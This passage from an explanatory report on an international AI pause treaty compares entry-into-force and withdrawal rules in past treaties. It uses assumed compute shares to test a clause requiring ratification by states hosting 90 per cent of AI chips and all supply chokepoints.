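| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and any 40 others | 21 months | Each of the three named states |
| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Each of the 44 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption | 15 months | Any group with more than a third of consumption |
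| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years | Any group with more than 45% of those emissions |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions | 11 months | Any group with more than 45% of emissions |

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reproduced by UNODA, let the treaty enter into force once three named countries and any 40 others had ratified it. The three were the only ones of the five nuclear powers in 1968 that wanted the treaty. France, China and India therefore couldn't delay it by staying out, but it began without them.

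The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, takes effect 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it, according to CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the list covers states that had nuclear power stations or research reactors and belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum that negotiated the treaty. The rule was meant to prevent any country with nuclear technology from remaining free to test a bomb, but it gave each of the 44 governments a veto. Critics warned in 1996 that this could make the treaty fail, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

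By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the test ban, but nine of the 44 had not. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 completed the treaty's membership in the Pacific, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*. This did not bring the ban closer to taking effect, because Tonga is not one of the 44.

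The nuclear test ban treaty is not yet in force, but its preparatory organisation in Vienna, which costs about $140 million a year, has finished 90 per cent of a monitoring network that detected every North Korean test. Members can't demand an inspection on the ground until the treaty is in force, and the big powers' restraint is voluntary. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that late in 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. Governments could similarly build a chip register before a pause treaty took effect, but no country would have to let inspectors in until then.

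If the nuclear test ban had needed ratification by any 60 countries, it would have entered into force long ago, but the United States and China would still have been free to test. A rule requiring ratification by states with 90 per cent of the world's warheads would have kept it out of force, since the United States alone owns about two-fifths of them. An entry-into-force rule only determines whether other countries start without a missing superpower, and can't make up for its absence.

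The ozone and climate treaties tied entry into force to the ratifying countries' share of the harmful activity. UNEP's *Article 16* fixes the base year for the Montreal Protocol at 1986, so no country could gain more weight by using more CFCs. It also does not count the European Community's ratification in addition to those of its member states. American negotiators first wanted a threshold of 90 per cent, which could have let Japan or the Soviet Union block the treaty alone.

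Kyoto's rule did not initially give any single country a veto. The United States produced 36 per cent of the relevant emissions and Russia 17 per cent. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the treaty could not reach the 55 per cent threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The Paris Agreement avoided this problem by counting all countries' emissions. The United States and China together had about 38 per cent, too little to block it. Ratifying was also easy because governments set their own targets.

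### Counting countries or naming them

The simplest rule is for an AI treaty to enter into force after a set number of ratifications. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, would take effect 60 days after the second. The United States and China could therefore bring it into force quickly, but so could Tonga and Vanuatu, which have almost no AI development to pause.

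A treaty that needs few ratifications can still be slow to enter into force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It sets principles for using AI and doesn't limit training. LexBlog reports that it needs five ratifications, including three from Council members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that by October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification. The Council of Europe's announcement of May 2026 says that ratification was the European Union's. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the required three.

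If a treaty names the states that must ratify it, it cannot enter into force without them. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues has no separate article on entry into force, but it makes the United States and China the first members of its Executive Council, so in practice it needs both. Giving each of them a veto over entry into force is probably unavoidable. Requiring ratification by every country that could host a forbidden training run would repeat the nuclear test ban treaty's mistake of giving too many states a veto, and the list would go out of date as training got cheaper.

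The middle-power proposal delays its penalties until members have 20 per cent of world GDP and population. These shares measure economic weight and popular support, but are a poor measure of how many AI chips the treaty covers.

### A clause based on 90 per cent of AI chips

Suppose a pause treaty takes effect once the states that have ratified it host 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and include every state with a supply chokepoint. In the table, the American and Chinese shares follow Epoch AI's rounded estimates for compute added since 2022, and the other shares are assumptions.

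| Country or group | Assumed share of AI compute | Supply chokepoint |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Chip design and some memory |
| China | 10% | None |
| European Union | 5% | Lithography machines, in the Netherlands |
| United Arab Emirates | 3% | None |
| Japan | 2% | None |
| India | 2% | None |
| South Korea | 1% | Memory |
| Taiwan | 1% | Chip fabrication |
| Everyone else | 4% | None |

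The United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have 91 per cent, so the treaty could enter into force without the Emirates, India or anyone else. The United States has a veto because of its chips and its chokepoints. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan host few AI chips, but each also has a veto because of its chokepoints.

A rounding error could decide whether China can block the treaty alone. It could do so with 10.1 per cent, but if it stayed out with exactly 10 per cent, the treaty could still enter into force if every other country ratified. China would therefore have a reason to declare slightly more chips than it had, and the others would have a reason to dispute the count. The clause would also have to specify whether an American company's chips in Abu Dhabi count as American or Emirati.

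The chokepoint condition is open to similar arguments. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's machines, and Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use. If these products count as chokepoints, Germany and Japan also get vetoes.

Taken literally, the clause could never be met, because most governments wouldn't accept a ratification from Taiwan. It would work better if it required inspectors to have access to every chokepoint factory, regardless of which countries had ratified. Beijing might accept inspections in Taiwan under an arrangement like the one for Taiwan's nuclear reactors.

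Suppose the Emirates stay out and double their chips while other governments are still ratifying. The world total rises from 100 units to 103, and the ratifying states' share falls from 91 to 88 per cent. If the clause counts current chips, the treaty can't start until another country, such as India, joins. If China doubled its chips instead, everyone else together would have only 82 per cent, so China could block the treaty by building data centres.

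Fixing the date of the count, as the Montreal Protocol did, would prevent this. The treaty would then start on schedule, but its real coverage would be lower than the official figure. The gap could grow quickly, because the stock of AI chips grows much faster than CFC use did.

If the Emirates doubled their chips after the treaty had taken effect, the members would still be bound. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't normally end just because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, and a fall in the members' share of chips would presumably not end it either. With 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, the doubling would take the Emirates from 600,000 to 1.2 million, enough to finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 24 days instead of 48.

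Even 90 per cent coverage would leave 2 million H100-equivalents outside the treaty, enough for the same run in about two weeks if one project had them all. Negotiators could add a condition that no single non-party has more than 100,000, but that would give a veto to every country above the limit, including the Emirates and India. It would be better to use the limit to decide which non-parties members should pressure first.

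### Joining later, and joining in stages

A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty today is bound at once, but it has up to 18 months from the start of talks to bring its inspection agreement into force. That delay would be too long for AI, since a thousand unmonitored H100s can complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Members of a pause treaty should therefore register a newcomer's existing chips before selling it more.

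The draft by Scher and colleagues gives members 120 days after the treaty takes effect to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. A country that joined three years later would have missed this deadline, so new members would need a separate one. The 2023 draft would bind a new member after 30 days, but leaves the details of inspections to later negotiations.

Late joiners might also be tempted to train a forbidden model before they join. Scher and colleagues apply the same cut-off date to everyone, so members can keep using models that existed when the treaty took effect, but can put only a limited amount of further training into them. If each newcomer could instead keep whatever it had built by its own joining date, countries would have a reason to delay joining. The treaty would still need a rule on whether a newcomer must delete a forbidden model.

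Some treaties let existing members turn applicants away. A country from outside the Council of Europe can join its AI convention only with unanimous approval. In a pause treaty, such a rule could let one government keep a rival out even if the rival's membership would make everyone safer.

Countries could take on their duties gradually. Scher and colleagues outline a staged plan in which other countries first declare their data centres on the same standard forms as the United States and China, and later accept limits on training. This would let a government practise being inspected before it accepted any limits, but a country could stop at the declarations and still claim to be taking part.

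Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a conditional pause. Training above a compute threshold would be allowed under strict oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt it if the risks became unacceptable. Governments that don't yet believe a pause is necessary might find such a treaty easier to ratify. But the institutes would have to agree on the danger in time, and current tests can't certify that a model is safe.

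Governments can also attach conditions to ratification. Scheinman (2001), in *Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, describes how Russia's parliament approved the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START II) in 2000 but made its entry into force depend on the US Senate accepting related agreements. The parliament also reserved Russia's right to leave START II if the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Clinton administration never submitted the agreements to the Senate, and START II never took effect. China could similarly make joining a pause conditional on American export controls, or the United States could make joining conditional on inspections in China.

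### How hard it should be to leave

Most arms treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The member makes that judgement itself, so the notice period is often the only firm restriction.

| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| Nuclear test ban | 6 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
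| Paris Agreement | 1 year | Not in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | Cannot leave during an armed conflict |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Could not end before the close of 1936 |
| Global compute cap, 2023 draft | 6 months | Explain the extraordinary events |
| Finke, 2026 | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 1 year | Extraordinary events, and give up AI chips and chipmaking equipment |

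Finke bases the recommended four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if a non-party started building one to catch up. The period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one comparison. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

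Even without an exit clause, a member might be able to withdraw legally, because the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal, under strict conditions, after an unforeseen fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely case would be a non-party gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. If the treaty explicitly planned for that possibility, a member would find it harder to argue that the change was unforeseen.

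Finke's agreement would also expire after five years unless its members accepted conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two years. Scher and colleagues propose no expiry date, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. A fixed end date would be easier for a hesitant government to accept, but companies might spend the last year preparing to restart.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a state that withdraws must use its 12-month notice period to prove that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them. The team acknowledges that this goes further than the withdrawal clauses they found in other treaties. After leaving, the state could still face sabotage or military attack if it worked on superintelligence.

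These terms would make joining less attractive. A country with 1 per cent of the world's AI compute would lose chips worth about $6 billion at 2025 prices, including those its hospitals and banks relied on. The Executive Council could also amend the treaty without the country's consent, whereas an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the members that ratify it.

Suppose a government expects to gain 10 from a successful pause but sees a one-in-five chance that it will want to leave. If it would lose 5 by leaving, joining is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. If it would lose 60, joining is worth −4, and the government stays out.

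Easy exit has its own drawback, because a pause may depend on several members all staying in. If ten essential members each had a 3 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all ten would still be there after ten years would be 5 per cent. If harder terms cut the yearly chance to 0.5 per cent, the chance of keeping all ten would be 61 per cent. These numbers are invented too, and they assume that members decide independently. In reality, if one superpower gave notice of withdrawal, the other would probably do the same within days.

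A four-month notice period would let a large member legally prepare to restart training while the treaty still bound everyone. The United States has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, which could in principle finish a run of 10^27 FLOP two days after the notice expired. Under MIRI's terms, it would have to surrender those chips first, but a government determined to build superintelligence would probably refuse, much as North Korea kept its nuclear programme.

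Requiring a departing state to hand over its chips could still help warn the other members. If the state refused, they would have up to a year to react while inspectors still had a legal right to visit. But if it sat on the Executive Council, it could block decisions about its own chips unless the treaty suspended its vote. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Finke deliberately assumes that no such safeguard exists.

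Finke's terms would also let members leave and race to stay ahead of a dangerous outsider, whereas under MIRI's they would lose their chips if they left, so they would have to stop the outsider. Staying ahead would protect nobody if any superintelligence would be fatal, but if careful developers could build it safely, being unable to race might be the greater danger.

The naval powers found a third option in 1936, when Britain, France and the United States signed a treaty without Japan that let them exceed its limits on warships if a non-member did so first. In 1938, worried about Japanese construction, they raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons without leaving the treaty. A pause treaty could similarly let members raise the training limit together if inspectors or intelligence agencies found a non-member overtaking them, and keep MIRI's harsher terms for a member that left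 for any other reason.

That would remove one good reason to leave, but it would also let any capable outsider loosen the pause for everyone. Members would have to agree on what the outsider was doing, and a government that wanted to restart development might exaggerate the evidence. They would also need an upper limit that stayed fixed however far an outsider advanced, and they would again have to decide what to do when the outsider reached it.
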